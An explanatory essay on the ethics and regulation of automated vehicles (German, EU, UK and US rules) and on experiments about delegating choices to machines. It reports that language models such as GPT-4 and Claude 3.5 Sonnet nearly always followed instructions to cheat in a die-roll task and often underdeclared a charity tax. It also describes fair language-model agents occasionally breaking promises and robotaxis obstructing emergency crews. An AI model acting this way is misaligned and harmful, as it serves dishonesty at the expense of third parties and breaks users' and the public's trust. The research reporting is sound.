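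The protection for uninvolved people resembles Kauppinen's view that whoever brings the danger should bear it. But the Ethics Commission also refuses to make anyone sacrifice his own life just because he is using a vehicle. In one of its own examples, these principles conflict when a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. Doing so would impose that sacrifice on the driver, while staying on course may sacrifice the children. Both principles can hold only if staying on course doesn't count as sacrificing anyone, or if children playing on a road count as involved in its risks. The Ethics Commission doesn't define "involved". A sunbather in a park clearly isn't involved, but a cyclist takes part in traffic while creating little of its danger.

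Rule 8 states that nobody can program genuine choices between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question. That may be true, but the car on the hillside will still take some action, and the rule doesn't specify which one it should take.

### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 vehicles in areas that the authorities have approved. Under section 1e, as drafted in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill, such a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

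- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers how important each is and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal features.

Germany's provision on accident avoidance leaves out the Ethics Commission's ban on offsetting victims and its protection for people who are not involved. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a law article, describes the result as "(non-)regulation" and criticises the country's ambition to be an international role model. The omission is partly excusable because parliament's own experts had not agreed on whether the number of victims should matter. But it leaves manufacturers to decide whether a car should hit one person or five.

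It is also unclear whether the section prohibits favouring occupants, because having a seat in the vehicle may not be a personal feature in the way that age and sex are. The priority for human life causes another problem when the risk of death is very small. Suppose one manoeuvre has a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian, and another is certain to break a cyclist's leg. If life comes first however small the risk, the vehicle must break the leg. A planner that multiplies probability by severity would choose the first manoeuvre instead.

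The bill is more specific about breaking traffic rules. A vehicle that can continue only by breaking one must enter a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve it. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger road users or uninvolved people. For example, if a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a solid line, the vehicle stops and asks permission to cross the line. Behind a slow cyclist it can continue lawfully, so this procedure doesn't apply and the passenger has to wait. Several experts the Delft researchers interviewed would have had the vehicle cross the line.

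So far the section has had little practical use. The Bundestag's research service reported in May 2026 that manufacturers had not introduced Level 3 or Level 4 systems in Germany on any significant scale. It also noted that the keeper of a vehicle remains liable to accident victims, as with ordinary cars. A cyclist can therefore claim compensation without proving that the software gave too little weight to her safety.

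### The European Union

In 2020 a group of independent experts advised the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles. Jean-François Bonnefon, who had worked on the surveys about the social dilemma, chaired it. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a vehicle does in an unavoidable crash. To make roads safer and treat different types of road user more equally, it recommended judging vehicles by how they distribute risk throughout their driving. The planner from Munich applies much the same idea.

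Two of the group's recommendations directly concern people outside the vehicle. One is that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from the same amount of conventional driving. The other is that vehicles should adapt their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, so that pedestrians and cyclists don't have to adapt to the vehicles.

Unlike these recommendations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding. It governs the approval of driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, run between fixed points or park themselves. Like the German statute, it gives human life the highest priority and prohibits weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It also prohibits the vehicle from prioritizing the protection of people inside it over that of people outside.

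This would prohibit the policy that Car and Driver attributed to Mercedes-Benz and the egoist position on Contissa and colleagues' knob. But the wording doesn't prevent a vehicle from giving its occupants less protection than outsiders, so an altruist setting might be lawful.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account when a vehicle tries to avoid or soften a collision. Vulnerability can depend on age, which is a personal characteristic. The vehicle may consider a cyclist's lack of a metal shell, because that clearly isn't a personal characteristic. It is much less clear whether the vehicle may steer away from a frail pedestrian because he is more likely to die. The ban doesn't apply outside such emergencies, and German traffic law requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and elderly people, a rule that software would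 have trouble obeying if it couldn't recognise a child.

To protect occupants, one provision of the regulation states that a vehicle should normally not accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2.4 m/s² if passengers are standing or have no seat belts. At that rate, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, compared with about 5 metres at 7 m/s². The regulation allows harder braking in an emergency, but the manufacturer has to decide when the danger to a pedestrian ahead justifies throwing passengers to the floor. This conflict would arise less often at lower speeds, because the shuttle could stop gently in a shorter distance.

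The overall safety requirement is looser than the rule about occupants and outsiders. A vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that the overall risk to occupants and other road users may not be higher than with a comparable human-driven vehicle. Suppose that over the same distance, human-driven vehicles injure ten occupants and ten people outside, while automated ones injure two occupants and fourteen people outside. The automated vehicles appear to pass because the total falls from 20 to 16, although outsiders suffer 40 percent more injuries. They would fail the expert group's test, which applies to each category separately. Manufacturers also define their own acceptance criteria, though they must consider any available data on accidents and on the performance of careful human drivers.

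*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. It left the rules about risks to life unchanged but added detailed requirements for automated parking. A self-parking vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles that cross its path. At such low speeds, the law can require a vehicle to stop in time, so it doesn't have to include a rule for choosing whom to hit. The amendment makes it possible to approve self-parking vehicles in unlimited numbers, while other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

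### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard rather than a rule for choosing between lives. The transport secretary must issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The transport secretary must consult industry, road users and road safety groups before laying the statement before Parliament. The government invited evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The standard has little detail until the principles apply.

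The standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The study by Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's vehicles with human drivers in general, so the 68 percent reduction in crashes it found doesn't show how the vehicles compare with careful drivers.

Researchers make that comparison with a reference driver, a computer model of how an attentive, capable person would respond to a developing conflict. They reconstruct a conflict in simulation and run it once with the automated vehicle and once with the model in its place. If the model avoids the collision and the vehicle doesn't, the vehicle falls short of the standard in that case.

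UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already uses a simple model of a human driver. When another car starts to cut in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach her full braking rate of 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². If the other car is travelling 20 km/h more slowly, the gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres before she brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. She therefore avoids a collision if the gap was more than about 10 metres when she first noticed the car moving across, and an automated vehicle should avoid one too.

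Allowing her another half second to react would raise that distance to about 13 metres. A vehicle that hit a car cutting in 11 metres ahead would then be excused, although it would have failed the original test. Whoever sets the reaction time therefore decides which collisions other road users can expect a vehicle to prevent.

Waymo has used a more detailed model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict. In 2022 John Scanlon and colleagues at the company tested this model and Waymo's software in simulations of 16 situations from fatal crashes in which somebody else had started the conflict. The model driver avoided 10 of the collisions and the software avoided 12. The result is encouraging, but the number of cases is small, and Waymo built both the software and the benchmark.

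In a 2026 paper in Nature Communications, researchers from Waymo and TU Delft proposed a broader model of how people avoid collisions. Their simulated driver gathers evidence that something is wrong, then chooses whether to brake, steer or do both. The researchers compared it with human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming vehicle enters the driver's lane. A single model that handles both would be more useful to a regulator than a separate formula for each situation. But a realistic model also reproduces people's delays and mistakes, and a regulator would still have to decide which of these to accept from a careful and competent driver.

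Comparisons with a reference driver also mainly test how a vehicle responds once a conflict has begun. A careful driver would have slowed down before the blind side lane and might have avoided the conflict altogether. A test that starts when the cyclist appears would not measure that caution. A regulator could start the simulation earlier, but would then need a model of how fast careful people drive past side lanes, which varies from person to person.

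Governments are also trying to agree on common rules through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes technical regulations that many countries use. Its draft global regulation on automated driving would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and to let auditors examine how it manages safety. The forum planned to vote on the draft in June 2026. Under the agreement that European countries and Japan use, governments then have six months to object, so the regulation could take effect at about the start of 2027 at the earliest. The United States belongs to a separate agreement and would decide for itself whether to adopt the rules.

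### First responders and federal standards in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, but none of those standards yet covers how well automated software drives. The federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after problems appear, through recalls and investigations such as those into Tesla's system.

In July 2026 NHTSA published a letter to robotaxi operators about vehicles that get in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, who wrote that over several months it had identified a clear pattern of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Such scenes, he wrote, "are not rare or extreme edge cases". NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of the year to hear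 how they would fix the problem, and was prepared to take enforcement action against those that didn't.

These incidents suggest that stopping isn't always the cautious choice. German and EU rules rely on a vehicle stopping safely when it can't continue. The EU rules require it to stop in the safest possible place, taking surrounding traffic into account, but a vehicle that fails to recognise an ambulance can't account for the harm of blocking one. Its occupants may be safe while a patient loses minutes that determine whether he survives. A planner that treats delay as a minor inconvenience would badly underestimate that harm.

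Later in July NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to an opinion article in Streetsblog. The article proposes that the standards also test situations where ordinary rules don't apply, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Manufacturers would have to show what the vehicle does, what happens when its confidence drops, and what a remote operator may authorise. They would also publish a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how their vehicles behave around cyclists, pedestrians, school buses and emergency crews. Other road users would then know what to expect, but the contract wouldn't settle how the vehicles should treat them.

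### What remains undecided

The table compares how the European texts deal with conflicts between people's interests.

| Text | Protection of life first | Weighting by personal features | Weighting by number | Occupants against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017 | Yes, before animals and property | Prohibited | No offsetting of victims; general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No duty to sacrifice oneself, but no sacrifice of the uninvolved |
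| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e, 2021 | Yes | Prohibited | No rule | No explicit rule |
| EU expert group, 2020 | Reducing physical harm is the basic aim | Left to general ethical principles | No fixed rule for crashes | No category of road user should face more risk than before |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Prohibited | No rule | Outsiders may not rank below occupants |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | No explicit ranking | No rule | No rule | No rule |

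Laws and guidelines are most consistent about personal features, which software rarely needs to consider in an emergency. They give much less guidance on how long to wait behind the cyclist on the narrow road. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a vehicle to keep an appropriate distance, respond to safety risks and avoid disrupting the flow of traffic "in an appropriate safety oriented way", but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable to avoid a given delay. Both earlier limits on waiting, five minutes or six seconds depending on whose delay counted, could therefore fit the regulation.

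Ordinary traffic law settles part of the question. German drivers must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere. The EU regulation requires automated vehicles to follow the traffic rules of the country they drive in, so passing any closer in Germany is unlawful, whatever the passenger would prefer. British drivers may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. That rule is a public decision about when a driver's delay justifies using the oncoming lane, and an engineer can program it directly. But such rules cover only a few situations, and they don't determine whether a vehicle should pass at 2 metres or 3, or how long it should wait for a better gap.

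The Ethics Commission leaves more room for personal choice than its rules on crashes might suggest. When discussing whether people may overrule the software, it treats a more aggressive driving style as a way of exercising autonomy, even if it is objectively unreasonable. It adds that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. This is a good argument against controlling risks that people take only with their own lives, but aggressive driving also endangers cyclists.

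Regulators would also have trouble finding out how vehicles divide everyday risk. The German bill requires a vehicle's keeper to store data when there is an accident, a near-accident, an unplanned swerve or an intervention by the supervisor. The EU regulation requires records of collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures, but of intentional lane crossings only if they come within 30 seconds before certain other events, such as a collision. A planned pass that frightened a cyclist but caused no incident might leave no record under either system. To check whether a fleet was treating cyclists fairly, a regulator would need routine figures on how closely its vehicles pass them, at what speed and after how long a wait. The Ethics Commission's rule 12 is a step towards such checks, as it calls for public guidance on how automated vehicles should be programmed and for an independent body to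 review it.

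## Do people treat others better or worse when a machine acts for them?

Where the law leaves a choice open, such as how long to wait behind a cyclist, the user may make it by picking a setting before the trip. Handing a decision to an agent in advance through an instruction, a setting or a goal is called delegation. In some experiments delegation made people more considerate than they were when acting for themselves, and in others it made them much less honest.

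### Programming a vehicle in advance

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five computerised experiments with 1,225 volunteers. The experiments compared people who programmed a vehicle with people who acted as drivers. Both groups chose whether to run the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the sake of the environment.

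This is a social dilemma. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running the air conditioning gives a driver 3 points of comfort, but its pollution takes 1 point from each of four drivers, including her. She gains 2 points by switching it on, whatever the others do. But if all four switch it on, each ends up a point worse off than if nobody had.

Participants were more likely to leave the air conditioning off when they programmed the vehicle than when they drove. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, this was true regardless of how selfish or selfless they rated themselves. The researchers hadn't expected this result because earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested people would show less concern for others when software represented them, Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*.

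Carne summarises the later experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. The second suggested that people cooperate more when programming a vehicle because short-term rewards are less salient, so they think more about the wider goal. Someone writing instructions the evening before, for example, doesn't feel the heat of waiting at a red light in August. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram their vehicles along the way, and it also appeared in an abstract dilemma unrelated to driving. Participants still changed their programs in response to their counterparts' behaviour.

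*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes another study by de Melo, in which people who acted through machines treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. The result was the same when participants stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation, without being told that they were programming anything. Deciding beforehand therefore seems to matter more than having a machine carry out the decision.

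Everyone in this dilemma bears a little of the harm, including the person who chooses. When a vehicle squeezes past a cyclist, the cyclist bears most of the risk and the user very little, so the user has less selfish reason to hold back. The experiments don't show that programming would make people as considerate in that situation.

### A target that everyone has to pay for

Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied a game in which six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose what they have left.

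A player who contributes 2 units every round keeps 20 if the others do the same. A player who contributes nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference, but can expect only 4 if the group falls short. Some participants played for themselves. Others decided only once, before the game, by choosing one of five ready-made agents to play for them or configuring their own. In the last set of groups, three people played alongside three agents from groups that had succeeded earlier.

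| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that participants chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants configured | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Few groups took part. If two more of the all-human groups had succeeded, their success rate would have been 83 percent and delegation would have had almost no advantage. Payoffs also varied more among people who delegated, so some gained more from the group's success than others.

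The researchers suggest that an agent works as a commitment device. Someone playing for herself may start generously and then stop paying because she is tempted or feels that others have let her down, while an agent keeps following the original plan. This fits their game, where nobody could change an agent once play had begun, but it can't fully explain the air-conditioning result, which held even when people could reprogram their agents.

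Many participants also wrongly believed that humans had contributed more than the agents. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 percent believed this, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. In the mixed groups that succeeded, 48 percent believed it, although the agents had contributed about 8 percent more. Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though delegating groups succeeded more often.

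### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) provides evidence on the other side from 13 experiments. In the basic task, a participant privately sees a die roll and reports the result, earning one US cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60 cents.

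In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine do it. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways:

- They wrote a rule stating which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- They picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated, and one always reported a six.
- They set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five notches in between.

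| Method | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Writing explicit rules | about 75% |
| Choosing training data | about 50% |
| Setting the dial | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest, so it doesn't depend on how they classified someone who turned the dial only slightly.

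Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to the discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine work out how to make it. But the researchers hadn't predicted the fall from 95 to 75 percent, and their explanation fits it less well because rules make the cheating explicit.

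### Would the agent refuse?

Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for a large language model (software that reads and writes text). About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked the model to cheat more often than they asked humans.

Nearly all the human and machine agents complied when told to be honest, but they behaved very differently when told to cheat on every roll. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, although they lost money by refusing.

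The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which cheating had an identifiable victim. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax. This time they did want slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83 percent of the income on average, compared with 85 percent for human agents. The language models followed about 60 percent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully.

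The researchers then tried three guardrails, messages meant to stop a model from misbehaving. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, one stated that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and one prohibited misreporting under any circumstances. They placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. Most versions reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The explicit prohibition at the end of the user's request worked best, but needing a new one for every task is inconvenient for developers. All four models are now old, so current models may comply more or less often.

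A taxi driver may also refuse a passenger's request to run a red light. Conventional driving software follows its cost function and constraints, so any refusal must come from limits that engineers set. The guardrail results suggest, though only by analogy, that a specific limit, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, will protect people better than a general aim of driving considerately.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

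Perhaps people cooperate when they have to decide explicitly and in advance, while a vague goal lets them act selfishly without feeling responsible. This would explain why people who programmed vehicles were considerate and people who set the profit dial were not. It wouldn't explain why people who wrote explicit rules for reporting die rolls were less honest than people who reported their own rolls, since the rule writers had also decided in advance and knew exactly what they were asking for.

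A better explanation may be that deciding in advance weakens whatever a person would feel most strongly in the moment. In a hot car, people feel tempted to switch on the air conditioning. When reporting die rolls, they feel uncomfortable about lying. A person who reports her own rolls has to face that discomfort ten times, but only once if she writes a rule instead. Delegation would then help when people's feelings in the moment would lead them to behave badly, and do harm when those feelings would have stopped them. A vague goal makes that harm worse. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which varied timing and vagueness independently in the same task.

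Research on human delegates also suggests that the task matters more than whether the delegate is a machine. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and colleagues review, people who had to divide money with a stranger tended to hire the agent who gave away the least, and people who would otherwise have been generous used delegation to avoid blame. But in games where a group had to reach a target, delegating to another person increased contributions.

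Careful advance planning does not guarantee cooperation either. The same review cites experiments in which people designed software to negotiate or trade for them and made it more selfish than people are when they bargain face to face. Designers who think of an encounter as a contest may write software to win it. A manufacturer could therefore influence which settings users choose by describing a merge as a manoeuvre to share or as a gap to take.

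### What does a driving-style menu resemble?

Köbis and colleagues cite Tesla's "chill" and "assertive" modes as an example of how people already delegate driving, but they didn't test such modes. A profile called "Hurry" or "Mad Max" seems closest to the profit dial in their study. The user picks a goal or a mood, and the software works out the speeds and the gaps between cars. She never has to say "drive 15 mph over the limit" or "roll through the stop sign", which she might hesitate to do.

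When people choose their car's settings also matters. Someone who sets up her car on a quiet Sunday is in much the same position as de Melo's programmers. But if she switches to a faster profile because she is already late, she is deciding when she is most tempted and using a vague setting to do it, which combines the less favourable condition from each set of experiments.

The comparison has weaknesses. A user sitting in the car sees it pass close to a cyclist, whereas the machine in the die-roll experiment cheated out of sight. Seeing the consequences may restore some of the moral discomfort, particularly for a Level 2 driver, who must supervise the car. Choosing "Hurry" also isn't dishonest in itself, since there may be a legal, safe way to save time.

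Manufacturers could make the menu more like a set of rules by stating what each profile does, such as how far it follows behind the car in front and how much room it leaves a cyclist. The die-roll results suggest this would help, but many people would still choose selfishly. Defaults may also help. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a Chinese study that also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle, let participants modify decisions a system had already made. Their final choices were more cooperative when the system's initial choices were more cooperative. Manufacturers could use this tendency by having cars start every trip in their most considerate profile.

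People can also delegate by choosing an agent based on its record. When Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If buyers choose cars this way, a reputation for pushing through traffic could become a selling point, and better menus wouldn't prevent that.

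### When the software does only part of the driving

Most drivers with some automation still do much of the driving themselves, and partial automation also changes how they treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet. Two cars started from opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly, but pulling off the road to give way cut the driver's speed by 75 percent.

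Game theorists call this situation the game of chicken. Each driver does best if the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. In some pairs, both cars had automatic braking, which stopped them one time before they could collide. In others, both had automatic steering, which made them swerve at the last moment. The table uses invented points to show how automatic steering changes the game.

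| What you do | What the other driver does | Your points, manual driving | Your points, automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | Goes straight | 0 | 9 |
| Go straight | Gives way | 10 | 10 |
| Give way | Goes straight | 6 | 6 |
| Give way | Gives way | 6 | 6 |

A manual driver who expects the other car to keep coming does better by giving way, and two manual drivers who take turns average 8 points each. With automatic steering, going straight is better whatever the other driver does.

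When pairs couldn't communicate, exactly one driver gave way in 35 percent of rounds with manual driving, 49 percent with automatic braking and 5 percent with automatic steering. Other pairs could send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you", which raised the share of rounds in which drivers took turns from 5 to 25 percent with manual driving and from 7 to 32 percent with automatic braking. With automatic steering, nobody took turns, with or without messages. Shirado and colleagues think the two systems had different effects because automatic braking gives people time to decide, while automatic steering makes the decision for them.

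They also measured social value orientation, the angle that Schwarting and colleagues used for merging drivers. Drivers behaved almost purely selfishly 14 percent of the time in manual cars and 79 percent of the time with automatic steering. The researchers assigned the cars at random, so the drivers' characters can't explain the difference.

The selfishness did little material harm when both cars had the same equipment. Drivers with automatic steering had fewer collisions and earned more than those in any other condition, including the pairs that took turns. More troubling, 15 pairs who lost automatic steering halfway through the game showed no significant increase in giving way over the next five rounds. Five rounds are too few to show how long such a habit would last in traffic, but a driver who moves between an assisted car and an ordinary one might carry it with her.

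Both cars in a pair always had the same equipment, so the experiment doesn't show how a driver with automatic steering treats someone without it, such as a cyclist.

### How people treat somebody else's machine

Other road users generally treat an agent acting for somebody else worse than they treat a person. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to be more selfish when computer players are present. Researchers call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* that it also appears in traffic, where human drivers are more likely to refuse right of way at junctions to an automated vehicle than to another human driver.

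Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could remove the penalty. Their 1,152 participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged two rounds of messages before each choice, and participants knew whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. The researchers gave each machine one of three personas. The cooperative one tried to help its partner, the selfish one cared only about its own payoff, and the fair one balanced its own interest against the common one, slightly favouring its own.

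Participants cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the selfish agents, and also less with the cooperative agents, even though these almost always cooperated. In a survey afterwards, people who had met fair agents expected most other participants to cooperate with them. Those who had met cooperative agents were divided about whether others would cooperate in return or exploit them. These expectations were the strongest predictor of whether a person cooperated.

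Some of the penalty remained, since people still broke promises to fair agents more often than to other people. The fair agents sometimes broke promises too, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. The three kinds of agent also differed in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that breaking promises helps. Copying it on the road would be dangerous, because a vehicle that signals it will wait and then drives off could kill someone. Designers might more safely copy the fair agents' refusal to give in every time, because road users may learn to exploit a vehicle that always yields. The result gives some practical support to mild partiality about time, but not about safety.

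Displays of emotion can also reduce the penalty. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, recruited 945 people in the United States and Japan for 20 rounds of the same dilemma. Participants thought they were playing with either a person or a machine, shown as a virtual face, but their counterpart was always a script. When the face appeared to come from the other culture, they cooperated 41 percent of the time with supposed humans and 34 percent with supposed machines. The gap disappeared if the face looked happy after both sides had cooperated and sorry after the counterpart had exploited the participant. With a face from the participant's own culture, there was no significant gap to begin with. An automated vehicle could acknowledge a driver who lets it in, even though it has no face.

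*Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines*, an online experiment with 1,198 participants, found that people were also considerably kinder to a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. In a game where participants decided how much money to give away, they were almost twice as willing to share when they knew this as when they had no information about who benefited, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. People who had no information tended to believe whatever suited them.

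Drivers may do the same with robotaxis. Someone who wants to cut in front of one can tell himself it is empty, which is often true. A passenger behind tinted glass then loses the courtesy he would have received if he were driving. Making passengers easier to see might help them, but would give them somewhat less privacy.

### From a game to a road

Many of these experiments used small sums of money, and none put anyone in physical danger. They are still useful. Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating in the die-roll task predicts real behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport. But passing a cyclist too closely is very different from reporting a false six, and fear of hurting someone might restrain people more than fear of being a cheat.

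In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found with another 240 people that realism can change the results. Half of the pairs drove real robot cars by remote control, and the other half virtual cars in a matching digital space. Those with real cars had fewer conflicts and took turns more often when they could communicate. Experiments done entirely on a screen may therefore underestimate how considerate people are in traffic. With automatic steering, however, most of the benefit of realism disappeared, so an artificial setting doesn't seem to explain the more worrying finding from the first experiment.

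Unlike traffic, the games also give both players the same choices and the same amount to lose. A driver who misjudges a pass may damage a mirror while the cyclist breaks her hip. The robot-car drivers also met the same person ten times in a row, so a favour could be returned in the next round. Most drivers will never knowingly meet the same cyclist again, and turn-taking between strangers relies on shared custom rather than repayment. Neighbours who meet every morning on a narrow lane are closer to the experiment than drivers in a city centre, where robotaxis mostly operate.

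## How should vehicles settle who goes first?

Traffic law often decides who goes first when two vehicles meet at a gap wide enough for one, or when a pedestrian reaches the kerb as a car approaches. People settle the remaining cases with eye contact, a wave or a flash of the headlights. An automated vehicle communicates mostly through how it moves, and the people around it soon learn what to expect.

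### A pedestrian who knows the vehicle will stop

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball analysed such encounters as a game of chicken. This game is more lopsided than the one between the robot-car drivers on the single-lane road, because only the pedestrian is likely to be seriously hurt. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, Millard-Ball notes that on most streets pedestrians give way even when they have priority.

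Pedestrians have more reason to step out in front of vehicles that reliably stop, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier overtaking example, a serious injury counted as 10,000 hours of lost time, or 36 million seconds. If crossing at once saves a pedestrian ten seconds, stepping out is worthwhile only if her chance of serious injury is below 1 in 3.6 million. Suppose 1 in 100,000 human drivers would fail to stop and would seriously injure her. Her expected loss is then 360 seconds, so she waits. If the figure for automated vehicles is 1 in 10 million, her expected loss is 3.6 seconds, and she crosses because that is less than the ten seconds she saves.

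Once a pedestrian is in the road, stopping delays the vehicle's passenger by a few seconds and driving on could kill her, so any acceptable program stops. The pedestrian knows this before she leaves the kerb. Millard-Ball observes that a good way to win at chicken is to prefer death to losing, but no manufacturer can build that preference into a car.

In dense city centres, he expects pedestrians to cross where they like, cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane, and automated vehicles to be slow enough that some people walk or cycle instead. Vehicles may also cut in front of cars whose software is sure to brake. Cities could respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or give more streets over to pedestrians. A passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Game theory* (2017) adds that some people might keep driving themselves because pedestrians would still fear human drivers.

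"Exploiting" is an unfair word when a pedestrian walks onto a marked crossing in front of an automated vehicle, because she is only taking the priority that human drivers have been denying her. The word fits better if she walks out between junctions and holds up a bus with fifty people aboard. The prediction also depends on most of the traffic being automated. If every second car has a human driver, a pedestrian who can safely step in front of a robotaxi may still have to wait for a human driver in the next lane.

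### Making the vehicle more assertive

An operator loses money whenever its vehicles hesitate, and the passengers get impatient. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo was making its vehicles "confidently assertive", because overly passive ones were disrupting traffic. That phrase could cover very different changes. A vehicle might set off promptly when its turn comes at a four-way stop, which disadvantages nobody. It might edge forward to signal that it is about to go. Or it might accept smaller gaps in oncoming traffic, which saves its passenger time by making other drivers brake.

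If the vehicle will always stop in the end, edging forward is a bluff that works only until people realize this. To deter the pedestrian in the example with a real threat, the vehicle would have to almost triple her chance of injury, from 1 in 10 million to more than 1 in 3.6 million. The extra danger would also fall on a child who ran out without considering the risk. A milder penalty, such as sounding the horn, might discourage some people without endangering them, but residents would have to put up with the noise.

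Assertiveness towards other drivers is easier to defend when the vehicle already has priority and only time is at stake. The earlier experiment with fair language-model agents gives this view some support. But a habit of going round obstacles can be wrong in unusual situations. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, on 6 November 2026 a driverless Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing freeway traffic so that officers could clear debris, and officers had to block it with their cars. The account does not link this to the changes of 2025, and the vehicle may simply have failed to recognise what the police were doing.

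### Robotaxis face to face

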